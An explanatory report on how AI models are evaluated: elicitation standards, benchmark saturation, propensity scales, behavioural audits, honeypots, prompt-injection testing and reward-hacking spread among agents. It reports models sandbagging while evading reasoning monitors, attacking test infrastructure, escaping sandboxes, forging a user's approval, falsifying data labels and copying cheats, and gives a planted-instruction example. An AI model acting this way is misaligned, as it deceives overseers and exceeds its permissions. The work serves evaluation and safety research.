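Appendix 3.2 of the Code of Practice requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" and sets two minimum standards. First, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk. For telephone fraud, this might be a gang with a competent programmer, a few thousand euros and a month to experiment. Second, testers must match the expected use of the model, including similar tools and software. Expected use includes products that the provider is planning or considering, as well as products that others have built with similar models, if the provider knows of them and cannot rule out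 the same use of its own model. If call centres already connect rival voice models to telephone lines and customer records, the provider has to test its model that way even if it offers the model only through a web page.

The Code also covers the time and resources needed to do this properly. Appendix 3.4, in the online copy kept by the Future of Life Institute, gives 20 business days as an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. It also requires enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that might lower the scores.

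The weak point is that the provider chooses which misuse actors to consider. It can meet the first standard with a few clever prompts if it assumes a lone amateur, but has to do much more if it assumes organised criminals. An outside reader therefore needs to know which actor the provider assumed before judging the result.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had published on elicitation with Appendix 3.2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported methods such as repeated attempts, tools and improved prompts. Anthropic and OpenAI also reported using helpful-only versions, though OpenAI did not specify in its GPT-5 document which methods it had used in which tests. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud was "Not Mentioned". These companies may have done the work without describing it, but outsiders then can't tell whether a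 low score reflects a weak model or inadequate testing.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows a similar divide. It grades nine developers on risk assessment as a whole, using six indicators, so it does not isolate elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. Meta got a D+, xAI a D−, and DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral each got an F. The index was published in July and uses evidence the institute collected up to June 3, 2026, before the release of Astra.

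### Best performance and reliable performance

Testers who want to know the most that a model can do often let it try several times and count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. A customer who relies on the model wants to know how often it succeeds every time. These can be very different numbers. Suppose the voice model succeeds on 90% of tries and each try is independent of the others. Then over five tries:

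P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999

P(five successes) = 0.9⁵ = 0.59

The same model therefore succeeds at least once in five tries 99.999% of the time, but succeeds on all five only 59% of the time. A system card could correctly report either figure.

Whether a fraud evaluation should measure best performance or reliability depends on whether the gang can discard its failures. A gang that needs a recorded message in a cloned voice can make five and send the best, so best performance matters. Reliability matters in a live call with the same voice, because every reply has to be convincing. If the call takes ten replies and each has a 90% chance of being convincing, the whole call succeeds only 35% of the time.

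Evaluators need to run repeated attempts because they cannot safely calculate the result from the score for one. The formula for doing so assumes that failures are a matter of luck, and often they are not. In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt. If its attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard, it should have solved about 96% within four attempts, but it solved only 68.7%, so it must have kept failing at many of the same tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, which is much closer to what the formula predicts.

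Results from an outside evaluator also show the difference between the two measures. Irregular, a security company, had Astra attempt ten long simulated cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra completed nine of the ten at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average of 27% for the previous model. The nine out of ten matters more if an attacker can try again unnoticed, while the 59% matters more if the first failure sets off an alarm.

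### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Under the logistic formula with a = 1, for example, a model whose ability is 5 points above a task's difficulty succeeds 99.3% of the time, and one 8 points above succeeds 99.97% of the time. On a test of 41 such tasks, both would usually score 100%. Evaluators would learn that both models are well above the level of the test, but not by how much.

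Astra reached this point on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. On ExploitGym, a test with much the same purpose, it scored 42.4%. The system card describes how the two tests work, and several differences help to explain the gap:

| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
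| Tasks | 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser | 869 flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other programs |
| Partial success | Earns credit | Earns nothing |
| Scoring | Combines five attempts at each flaw; one complete attack earns full marks | Counts only complete attacks that use the intended flaw |
| Astra's score | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's score | 78.5% | 30.3% |

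Both scores are correct, but someone who saw only the first might think that Astra could exploit any flaw, and someone who saw only the second might think that it usually fails. Astra's maximum score on ExploitBench also makes it harder to compare models. Its lead over Sol is 21.5 percentage points, which is the largest lead possible given Sol's score.

OpenAI also suspects that the perfect score overstates Astra's ability because Astra had learned about old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw in front of it, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. This would help a real attacker whose target had not fixed the older flaw, but it is weak evidence that Astra can exploit flaws it has not seen before. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the end of Astra's training data.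 Astra scored 39.0%. That score is also hard to interpret because some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so the highest possible score is unknown.

A saturated test is still useful if a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model above a certain capability level, because a perfect score on a test at that level is enough to show that the safeguards are due. But such a score cannot show how far above the level the model is, or whether the next model is more dangerous. OpenAI has retired two older cybersecurity tests for this reason and is considering retiring two of its biology tests.

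Harder tests can replace saturated ones. In Irregular's FrontierCyber, models must break into real software and hardware that contain no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven in the hardest group. A future model can therefore improve a great deal before this test saturates. The test is also closer to what an attacker would do, although it does not replace an uplift study.

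A fault in the test can also stop a score from rising, and a developer might mistake that ceiling for the limit of its model. SEC-bench Pro tests how well models find flaws in browser software. OpenAI found that its public scoring program could not always trace an attack to its cause, which capped accuracy. OpenAI added a second check by an AI agent and reported the problem to the test's maintainers.

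### Why a low score does not prove inability

A model may also do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. A model that can tell it is being evaluated might hold back if, for example, a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. The Code requires elicitation that minimises the risk of such deception.

Recent evidence suggests that developers cannot count on noticing sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform strategically without being caught when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. Clean-looking reasoning is therefore not enough to rule out sandbagging. The finding does not show that Astra sandbags on its own initiative, since OpenAI stresses that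 it comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to avoid detection.

Evaluators should therefore interpret high and low scores differently. Repeated success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may have causes other than inability, such as a disguised refusal, poor instructions, too little time or sandbagging.

An ability profile like those Zhou and colleagues produce could offer a partial check. Suppose the voice model handles difficult accents, whispers and singing, but fails to copy an ordinary speaker from a clean recording. That result is well below its other abilities, so the testers should look for a cause before recording it as a limit. The check would miss a model that held back equally on every task, because its whole profile would be too low and no single result would stand out.

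## How is propensity measured?

A model with more of a capability succeeds at more tasks, but with most propensities a model can fail by having too little or too much. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, illustrates this with risk aversion. A model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is best because it pays $15 on average, compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the third. A model with too much risk aversion takes the certain $10, and one with too little gambles on the $500.

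The voice model has a similar problem when asked to imitate real people. If it complies too readily, it clones a grandson's voice for a gang, and if it refuses too readily, it turns away a patient who wants a copy of her voice before she loses it to surgery. A test that only counted refusals would give the best score to a model that refused every request.

### A formula with two limits

The researchers place each propensity on a scale from about −3 to +3. For risk aversion, −3 is extreme recklessness, 0 is no bias and +3 is extreme caution. Each task has a lower limit, l, and an upper limit, u, and a model whose propensity θ lies between them will probably succeed. In the money example, the limits are −3 and 1, so a model would have to be very reckless to take the 1% chance but only mildly cautious to settle for $10.

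The formula multiplies two logistic curves of the kind used for capability. One rises at the lower limit, and the other falls at the upper limit:

P = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

Here σ(x) stands for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and P is the probability of success. The other two symbols, A and a′, are corrections. If the researchers had simply used the task's ordinary discrimination, a, and left out A, even a perfectly placed model would fall short of certain success. With a = 1 and limits of −2 and 2, its chance would peak at 0.78, and with limits of −0.5 and 0.5 it would peak at 0.39. A narrow band should mean that fewer models succeed, but a model in the middle of it should still do well. The researchers also wanted the chance at each limit to stay near 0.5, as it does when ability equals difficulty in the capability formula. They therefore normalise the curve in three steps:

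- They calculate half the width of the band, r = (u − l) / 2.
- They set a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1, which makes the curve steeper for narrow bands and hardly changes it for wide ones.
- They set A = 1 / σ(a′r)², which raises the peak to exactly 1.

For a task with limits of −2 and 2 and a = 1, r is 2, a′ is 1.65 and A is 1.075. The chance of success then depends on the model's propensity as follows:

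| Propensity θ | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 or −1 | 0.90 |
| 2 or −2 | 0.54 |
| 3 or −3 | 0.17 |

If the upper limit goes to infinity, the falling curve disappears and only the capability formula remains, so capability is the special case in which having more is never worse.

The width of the band depends on how much is at stake. Suppose a model that prefers red has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red will make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will. A task that demands neutrality therefore has a narrow band around zero, while a task that the propensity doesn't affect has no limits.

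Testers measure a model by giving it many tasks with known limits, recording which ones it gets right, and finding the value of θ that makes those results most likely. The formula doesn't determine what counts as a right answer, so someone has to decide. For example, a bank and a charity for people with speech loss might well set the voice model's upper limit in different places.

### Steering models and predicting their answers

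The researchers tested the method on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about). For each, they wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that mistakes would reflect bias rather than inability. GPT-4.1, a language model, set the limits using written descriptions of each level.

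Twelve models took the tests. Ten came from six families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Each model answered once without special instructions and once under each of seven instructions, which ranged from a strong bias in one direction (−3) to an equally strong one in the other (+3). If the method works, the measured propensity should follow the instruction. The correlation between the two was at least 0.9 for most combinations of model and propensity, but lower for some, such as GPT-4o on introversion (0.60). One estimate was too imprecise to be useful, with o1 scoring −13.68, give or take 393, for ultracrepidarianism under the −3 instruction.

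Scores also varied a good deal without instructions. Llama 3.2, for example, scored −2.79 on risk aversion, close to the reckless end of the scale. But since a short instruction can move most models along the scale, a propensity score describes a model together with its instructions.

The researchers then checked whether propensities help predict results on tasks written for other purposes. They used 360 questions, half of which could not be answered from the accompanying text, so a model that always answered would do badly. For each model, they trained one predictor on the 18 ADeLe ratings of what a question demands, and others on those ratings plus propensity ratings. They compared the predictors by AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5. The paper reports a usual gain of 0.02 or 0.03 from propensities. In its averages, adding the ultracrepidarianism rating raises AUROC by slightly less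 than 0.02, from 0.67–0.69 to 0.69–0.70.

They repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks, including a law school admission test and a civil service exam. For new questions from benchmarks the predictor had already seen, propensities added nothing detectable. For a benchmark it had not seen, propensities added 0.019 and improved the prediction for 10 of the 12 models, a small gain that is unlikely to be chance. Exam questions give models little opportunity to show recklessness or shyness, and the researchers expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social settings, which they have not yet tested.

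### Twenty-eight scales

In October 2026, some of the same researchers published *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, which has scales for 28 propensities. They include risk aversion, the need for power, the Big Five personality traits, altruism, Machiavellianism, and values such as tradition and security. Another is ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge, which is close to what the Code of Practice calls a tendency to hallucinate. None of the scales measures lawlessness, the entry in the Code most relevant to telephone fraud.

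GPT-4o wrote each of the battery's 8,376 questions to fit a chosen interval on the scale. A newer model, GPT-5.1, then estimated the interval from the question and the description of the scale, without seeing the chosen interval. It matched both limits exactly in 30.5% of cases and came within one level on both in 83.2%. The exact-match rate ranged from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy.

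The 83.2% figure shows only that two language models working from the same description roughly agree about the questions. It does not measure the battery's accuracy. No model took the test in this comparison, and the team did not estimate any AI system's propensity. If the Machiavellianism scale actually described ordinary hard bargaining, both models would still follow the description and agree just as often. The team acknowledges that there is no ground truth for the right interval.

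The standard of agreement is also lenient. Every stored interval extends to one end of the seven-level scale, so a rater that can identify a question's direction needs to do little else to get one of the interval's two limits right. To validate a model's score, researchers would have to show that it predicts something else, for example that models with high Machiavellianism scores manipulate people more often in conversation.

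### Asking a model what it would do

Questions like these, which describe a situation in a few lines and ask the model to choose, are a form of questionnaire. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are poor evidence about agents, because an agent is a language model inside software that feeds it information and carries out its commands. Inferring an agent's safety from a questionnaire requires assuming that the model's answers carry over to its behaviour inside that software, and that its behaviour carries over from the situations in the questionnaire to others. The paper mainly disputes the first assumption.

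Its main example is a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire, the model reads that its parameters will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must answer whether it would. A real agent in the same position would see messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, some files, and an email in which a colleague mentions tomorrow's update. It would have to work out for itself that the email concerned it and that copying was possible. It could also do anything a keyboard and mouse allow, rather than only answer yes or no. The questionnaire also relies on the model being able and inclined to predict its own behaviour accurately.

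Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and accept that only experiments can settle whether a model's answers match its behavior. Even so, the burden of proof seems to lie with whoever relies on the questionnaire. A voice model may answer that it would never pose as a relative to get money, yet do so ten minutes into a call, after a series of instructions that each looked harmless. Questionnaires can cover hundreds of topics in an afternoon, so they are a reasonable way to decide what to test more closely.

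### Fixed scenarios

Testers can instead put the model in a situation and record what it does. A fixed scenario gives every model the same set-up, which makes them easy to compare. One of OpenAI's tests gives the model a task that would normally require a web search, but no search tool. The test measures how often the model's final answer fails to mention that the tool was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol failed more than ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

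Fixed scenarios are also useful for confirming a suspicion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that staff noticed during training that some exercises gave the model a login screen but no password, and rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic built a test from other computer tasks to see whether the behavior had spread. All of its production models tried to obtain credentials in 100% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways around the system in about 20%. Anthropic then audited its computer-use exercises and temporarily withdrew about half of them from future training because they encouraged or allowed cheating.

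Like any benchmark, though, fixed scenarios can reveal only behaviours that someone thought to look for, and nobody would have written this test without first noticing the behaviour it measures.

### Automated behavioural audits

An automated behavioural audit covers more situations because the investigator, itself a language model, improvises. Anthropic gives the investigator a short description of a scenario. The investigator can then write the target model's instructions, play the user, invent tools and their results, or rewind the conversation and try something else. In some sessions the target works on a real but isolated computer. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen traits, including flattery, deception of users and willing cooperation with fraud. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions for each model it compared, based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions,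 most of them handwritten.

Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, but better than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It cooperated with misuse somewhat more than Opus 5 and was more likely to accept claims of permission it could not check. The second weakness would be serious in the voice model, because a fraudster can easily claim to work for the bank's security team.

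The scores are hard to interpret on their own. The judge rates every transcript on every trait, including traits that had little chance to appear, so the average depends on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic therefore uses the scores mainly to compare models. They do not measure how often a model would help with fraud in ordinary use.

The judge, Mythos 5, might also have been lenient because it is an older model from the same family. Anthropic tests for this bias by asking models to grade bad transcripts and telling them that either Claude or another company's model wrote them. Mythos 5.1 was 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when told the writer was Claude. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, so any leniency from Mythos 5 probably had little effect on this audit.

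Anthropic lists seven blind spots in the audit:

- The scenarios are not a sample of real use and may unfold differently from real events.
- Flaws in the simulated computers can reveal to the model that it is in a test.
- Very long tasks get limited coverage, although some models need many turns before they misbehave.
- The investigator plays any other agents in the scenario, which may not reproduce how teams of agents behave.
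- Most sessions are in English, so faults that appear more readily in other languages get too little weight.
- The audit uses jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, mostly to study misuse. It does not look for subtler changes in the model's behaviour afterwards.
- There are too few impossible tasks, which sometimes lead models to look for a way out of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they run.

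An incident during outside testing shows that such gaps matter. One of Anthropic's partners ran Fable 5.1 in a sandbox but let it send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same. Anthropic rates the incident as minor but acknowledges that its own evaluations missed what the partner caught.

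### Staged temptations

Testers can also look for a particular kind of misconduct by giving the model a reason to commit it. They assign a very hard task, make a forbidden shortcut available and see whether the model uses it. For example, they might tell the voice model to persuade a customer to confirm a payment before a deadline, leave a recording of the customer's daughter among its files, and see whether it imitates her without being asked.

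OpenAI built a test of this kind, called a honeypot, after its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on difficult problems from the ExploitGym benchmark. In ExploitGym, a model proves it has broken into a program by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. OpenAI selected some of the hardest problems and planted a second flag in the infrastructure around the test. Retrieving this second flag took real effort, but less than solving the assigned problem. A well-behaved model should recognise that the infrastructure is off limits, however often its legitimate attempts fail.

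At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs. In an updated version of the test, Sol attempted the attack in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%, while Astra again made no attempt. OpenAI's launch announcement reports a rate of 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same test, so Sol's exact rate is uncertain, but it is clearly higher than Astra's.

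It is less clear whether Astra behaves as well in other situations. OpenAI ran the test without its usual cyber safeguards and warns that two planted services provide only limited evidence about other settings. The company says it did not build honeypots into Astra's training to target this test, although it penalises cheating in training generally. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the set-up is contrived and that Astra often reasoned about how it would be graded. The essay also argues that Astra improved most in tests close to the Hugging Face incident and much less in realistic ones, as one would expect if OpenAI had fixed particular faults but not the underlying tendency.

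The system card allows a rough check of this argument, because it compares the same two models in several settings:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
| Obeys improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Tries to get around a safety monitor's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
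| The same, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Seriously oversteps in replayed coding tasks from OpenAI's staff | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The pattern partly supports the essay. Astra does better in every row, but the rate only halves in the replayed coding tasks, the most realistic setting. On the other hand, the rate also falls to zero in the test with the safety monitor, even though that test does not much resemble the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI built it after Astra's training had ended.

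Stronger evidence against a general change comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to OpenAI's card, the institute simulated a difficult security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked outside targets. In some attacks, it invented false identities to slip malicious code into software that other people use. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500, a thirtyfold reduction in the rate. Astra often considered whether the exercise was a simulation, so its behaviour on a real network might differ. But a model that passes up one kind of opportunity to misbehave can evidently take another.

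### How many trials rule out a rare behaviour

A result of zero is only as informative as the number of trials behind it. Suppose the true rate of failure is p and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. For 300 trials, that bound is 1 in 100. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

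Even if the voice model refuses 3,000 fraudulent requests in a row, its failure rate could be nearly 1 in 1,000. If criminals sent it 100,000 such requests a day, it might help with almost 100 of them.

Small tests can easily miss rare behaviour that larger ones find. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have found nothing 84% of the time. Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, according to OpenAI's card. The LessWrong essay gives Sol's rate as 0.36% instead of 36%, which makes Astra's improvement look far smaller than it was. When Apollo's prompts explained the harm that false labels would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, so its rate under that prompt is below about 1 in 6,700.

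The words "under that prompt" matter because the rule covers only situations like those the testers sampled. Suppose they write 100 scenarios and run each one 300 times, which gives 30,000 trials but only 100 situations. If one situation in 1,000 reliably triggers the bad behaviour, a random sample of 100 will include none of these situations about 90% of the time, however often the testers repeat each one. For the voice model, 300 different cover stories would be more informative than 300 repetitions of the same one.

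Some of the misconduct that Anthropic found in Fable 5.1 was so rare that most tests would miss it. When the company monitored its own staff's use of the model, it saw the model work around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval before it could delete something, so it invented a quotation from the user. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, even 4,100 independent trials would miss such behaviour about two times in three.

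This is the best argument for audits and staged temptations. By choosing situations in which misconduct is more likely, testers can find it in hundreds of runs instead of tens of thousands, but the rate they measure no longer applies to ordinary use. Even then, behaviour can be too rare to appear in any feasible number of investigations, which Anthropic regards as an inherent limitation of behavioural testing.

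A model could in principle exploit this limitation by misbehaving so rarely that a test would probably miss it. This would require controlling how often it misbehaves, and Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 can do that. Anthropic told the model to take a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name in a program, 1% of the time. When the prompt also included a random string or a procedure for making one, the model took the action occasionally, but less than 1% of the time. In the settings where it had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 attempts. By the 3/n rule, its rate in each of those settings was below 0.075%, far short of the 1% target.

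## How do tools, safeguards, computing power and scale change the result?

Most tests of capability and propensity compare several models in one setting. To find out what an affordance contributes, testers instead keep the model fixed and change something around it, such as its tools, filters, computing power or the number of copies running at once.

Suppose testers want to know whether the voice model can get a volunteer, who is playing a bank customer, to read out a dummy security code. They vary two things. The tool is a search of the customer's recent payments, and the extra computing power lets the model draft several replies and pick the best before it speaks. With invented numbers, the success rates might be:

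| | Ordinary computing power | Extra computing power |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 5% | 8% |
| Tools | 10% | 40% |

Tools alone add 5 points and computing power alone adds 3. If the two effects simply added up, the model with both would succeed 13% of the time. It actually succeeds 40% of the time, so 27 points come from the combination:

40 − 10 − 8 + 5 = 27

Drafting several replies doesn't help a model much when it knows nothing about the customer. Payment records give it some of that information, but they don't help much either if it has to use the first reply it writes.

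Removing the tools from the full set-up lowers success by 32 points, and removing the extra computing power lowers it by 30. A tester who instead added each one separately to the bare model would conclude that neither matters much. The removals are more useful for a release decision because they show how much the developer would reduce success by withholding either one.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten affordances that can each be on or off make 1,024 settings. Each setting also needs many calls. With 100 calls in each of the four cells, the margin of error on the 27 points is about 13 points either way, so a combined effect of 5 points could not be distinguished from chance. Testers have to choose which settings to test, and they should include the full set-up because they can't detect effects like the 27-point one without it.

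Some developers already define dangerous capabilities partly by the setting in which a model operates. OpenAI places GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity because the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access".

### A thousand attempts

Scale is an unusual affordance because it can change the outcome without making any single attempt better. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

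1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the voice model succeeds on 1% of its calls, 69 calls give it an even chance of succeeding at least once. A thousand calls raise that chance to 99.996% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) and would produce 10 successes on average.

Capping each account at 50 calls lowers the chance of at least one success to about 40%, but a gang with 20 accounts can still make 1,000 calls.

Detection changes the odds more. Suppose each call has a 1% chance of success and a separate 2% chance of provoking a complaint that shuts the line down. The chance of a success before the shutdown is then at most 1 / (1 + 2), or one in three, however many calls the gang planned to make. Testers should therefore record whether an attacker can fail repeatedly without consequences, along with the number of attempts.

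### One model, several configurations

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same parameters. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. A cybersecurity score for one can therefore be quite wrong for the other.

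The product name alone doesn't identify which configuration was tested. In part of Anthropic's system card, "Mythos 5.1" means the model accessed through the developer programming interface without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model), while "Fable 5.1" means the model on Anthropic's consumer website with the website's system prompt. Some tests also include a helpful-only version. On a simulated campaign to discourage people from voting, that version had a median score of 29.5 out of 32, while the fully trained versions refused the task.

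Even the system prompt can make a large difference. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 60% of the time through the API and 94% of the time on the website. A developer who builds on the API without instructions like the website's should expect a rate closer to 60%. For conversations about elections, the rates were 90% through the API and 88% on the website, which is no detectable difference.

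### Computers, browsers and robots

A model that operates a computer receives screenshots or terminal text and returns clicks, keystrokes or commands. It can therefore do much of what a person at a desk could do, including things that nobody thought to list as tools. Models are improving quickly at computer use, which Anthropic names among the areas where Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gained most over their predecessors.

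Anthropic also tests whether the model refuses to do harmful work on a computer. The test's 112 tasks cover surveillance and unauthorised data collection, harmful content, and large-scale abuse. Without additional safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 96 of the 112 tasks (85.71%). Claude Opus 5 refused 93.75%. In a separate test, Mythos 5.1 worked as a programming agent. It refused 90.3% of malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of requests that were harmless or had legitimate uses.

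These figures don't show whether giving a model a computer makes it more willing to do harm, because the tasks differ from those in ordinary chat. To find out, testers would have to make the same request in both settings. They might ask the voice model to write the script for a call from a grandson begging for bail money, and then ask it to place that call with a dialling tool. A model could refuse to write the script yet make the call after a dozen innocuous steps, or the other way round. The refusal rate also doesn't show whether the model completed the other 16 tasks, since a model that accepts a harmful task may still fail at it.

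OpenAI says Astra makes fewer mistakes than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated office work and, when working as an agent, handles requests to commit fraud more safely.

Desktop results are weak evidence about robots. Anthropic's card covers code, software tools, desktops and browsers, but has no robot evaluation. With a robot, the danger of an instruction often depends on what is in the room. "Hand her the bottle" is harmless if the bottle holds water, so the model has to recognise the hazard through a camera before a tendency to refuse can prevent harm. Testers would also need to vary speed, force, the distance to the nearest person, and whether someone can reach an emergency stop. They can reset a simulated desktop after each of 200 attempts, but they can't reset a damaged robot or an injured bystander. Most repetitions would therefore have to take place in simulation, and it would remain uncertain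 how well the simulated grip, weight and timing match the real machine.

### Planted instructions

An agent that reads emails, web pages or files may come across instructions an attacker has hidden there. If it follows them, the attacker has used the agent without having access to it. Evaluators call this prompt injection. An attacker targeting the voice model, for example, might add a line to a customer's file stating that the caller has already passed the security check.

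The results that Anthropic reports for Fable 5.1 vary widely between surfaces, meaning the kinds of environment in which an agent works:

| Surface and attacker | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | The same, with added protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
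| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an attack program from the security company Gray Swan that learns from its failures. The added protection was a set of probes that inspect what the agent reads before it acts. The browser test used attacks from earlier work against Claude Opus 4.7, and the protected version also had a filter on the agent's actions.

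Which surface is weakest depends on who is attacking. In the table, coding appears weakest and computer use appears safe, but a different Gray Swan test, with 1,804 attacks from public competitions, found the opposite order. Against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and never with other software tools. A developer therefore cannot safely test one surface and assume the others are stronger.

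The coding results also depend on which model answered. Fable 5.1's safeguards include a filter that passes suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which replies instead. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the cases it handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 handled. The 9.26% in the table is therefore almost entirely a result for Opus 4.8.

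The rate for Claude Sonnet 5, which never handed requests over, was 0.3%. Anthropic attributes nearly all of the gap between the two models to the filter, but a buyer who compared only the rates might think that Fable 5.1 itself was 30 times easier to hijack. The filter was meant to prevent misuse in cybersecurity, but it made the product more vulnerable to planted instructions. Testing either the model or the filter alone could not have revealed this.

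The filter controlled which requests reached Fable 5.1 and probably sent those that looked most like hacking to the older model, so we can't yet conclude that Fable 5.1 itself resists these attacks. Testers would have to run the same attacks with the filter off to separate the model's resistance from the filter's effect.

Repeated attempts on the older Fable 5 were far from independent. In computer use, 2.50% of attacks on it succeeded. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have breached almost all 14 scenarios, but the attacks breached only 6. An attacker may therefore gain more by trying a thousand different targets than by attacking one target a thousand times.

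The browser result of zero successful attacks calls for similar caution, because the 1,100 attempts covered only 110 situations. By the 3/n rule for results of zero, the protected agent could still be vulnerable in nearly 3% of such situations. The attackers also hadn't adapted their methods to the added protection.

### Agents in groups

Developers increasingly run agents in teams, where each agent reads what the others have written. The other agents are then part of its setting.

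*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when one agent in a group cheats. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It was instructed not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated.

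When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each entry labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All the agents used the same model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and had the same rule against cheating.

Vaid then changed one feature of the record at a time. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, and they often mentioned it in their reasoning. But permission can't fully explain the copying, since a rejected cheat still shows the next agent a method that passes the test.

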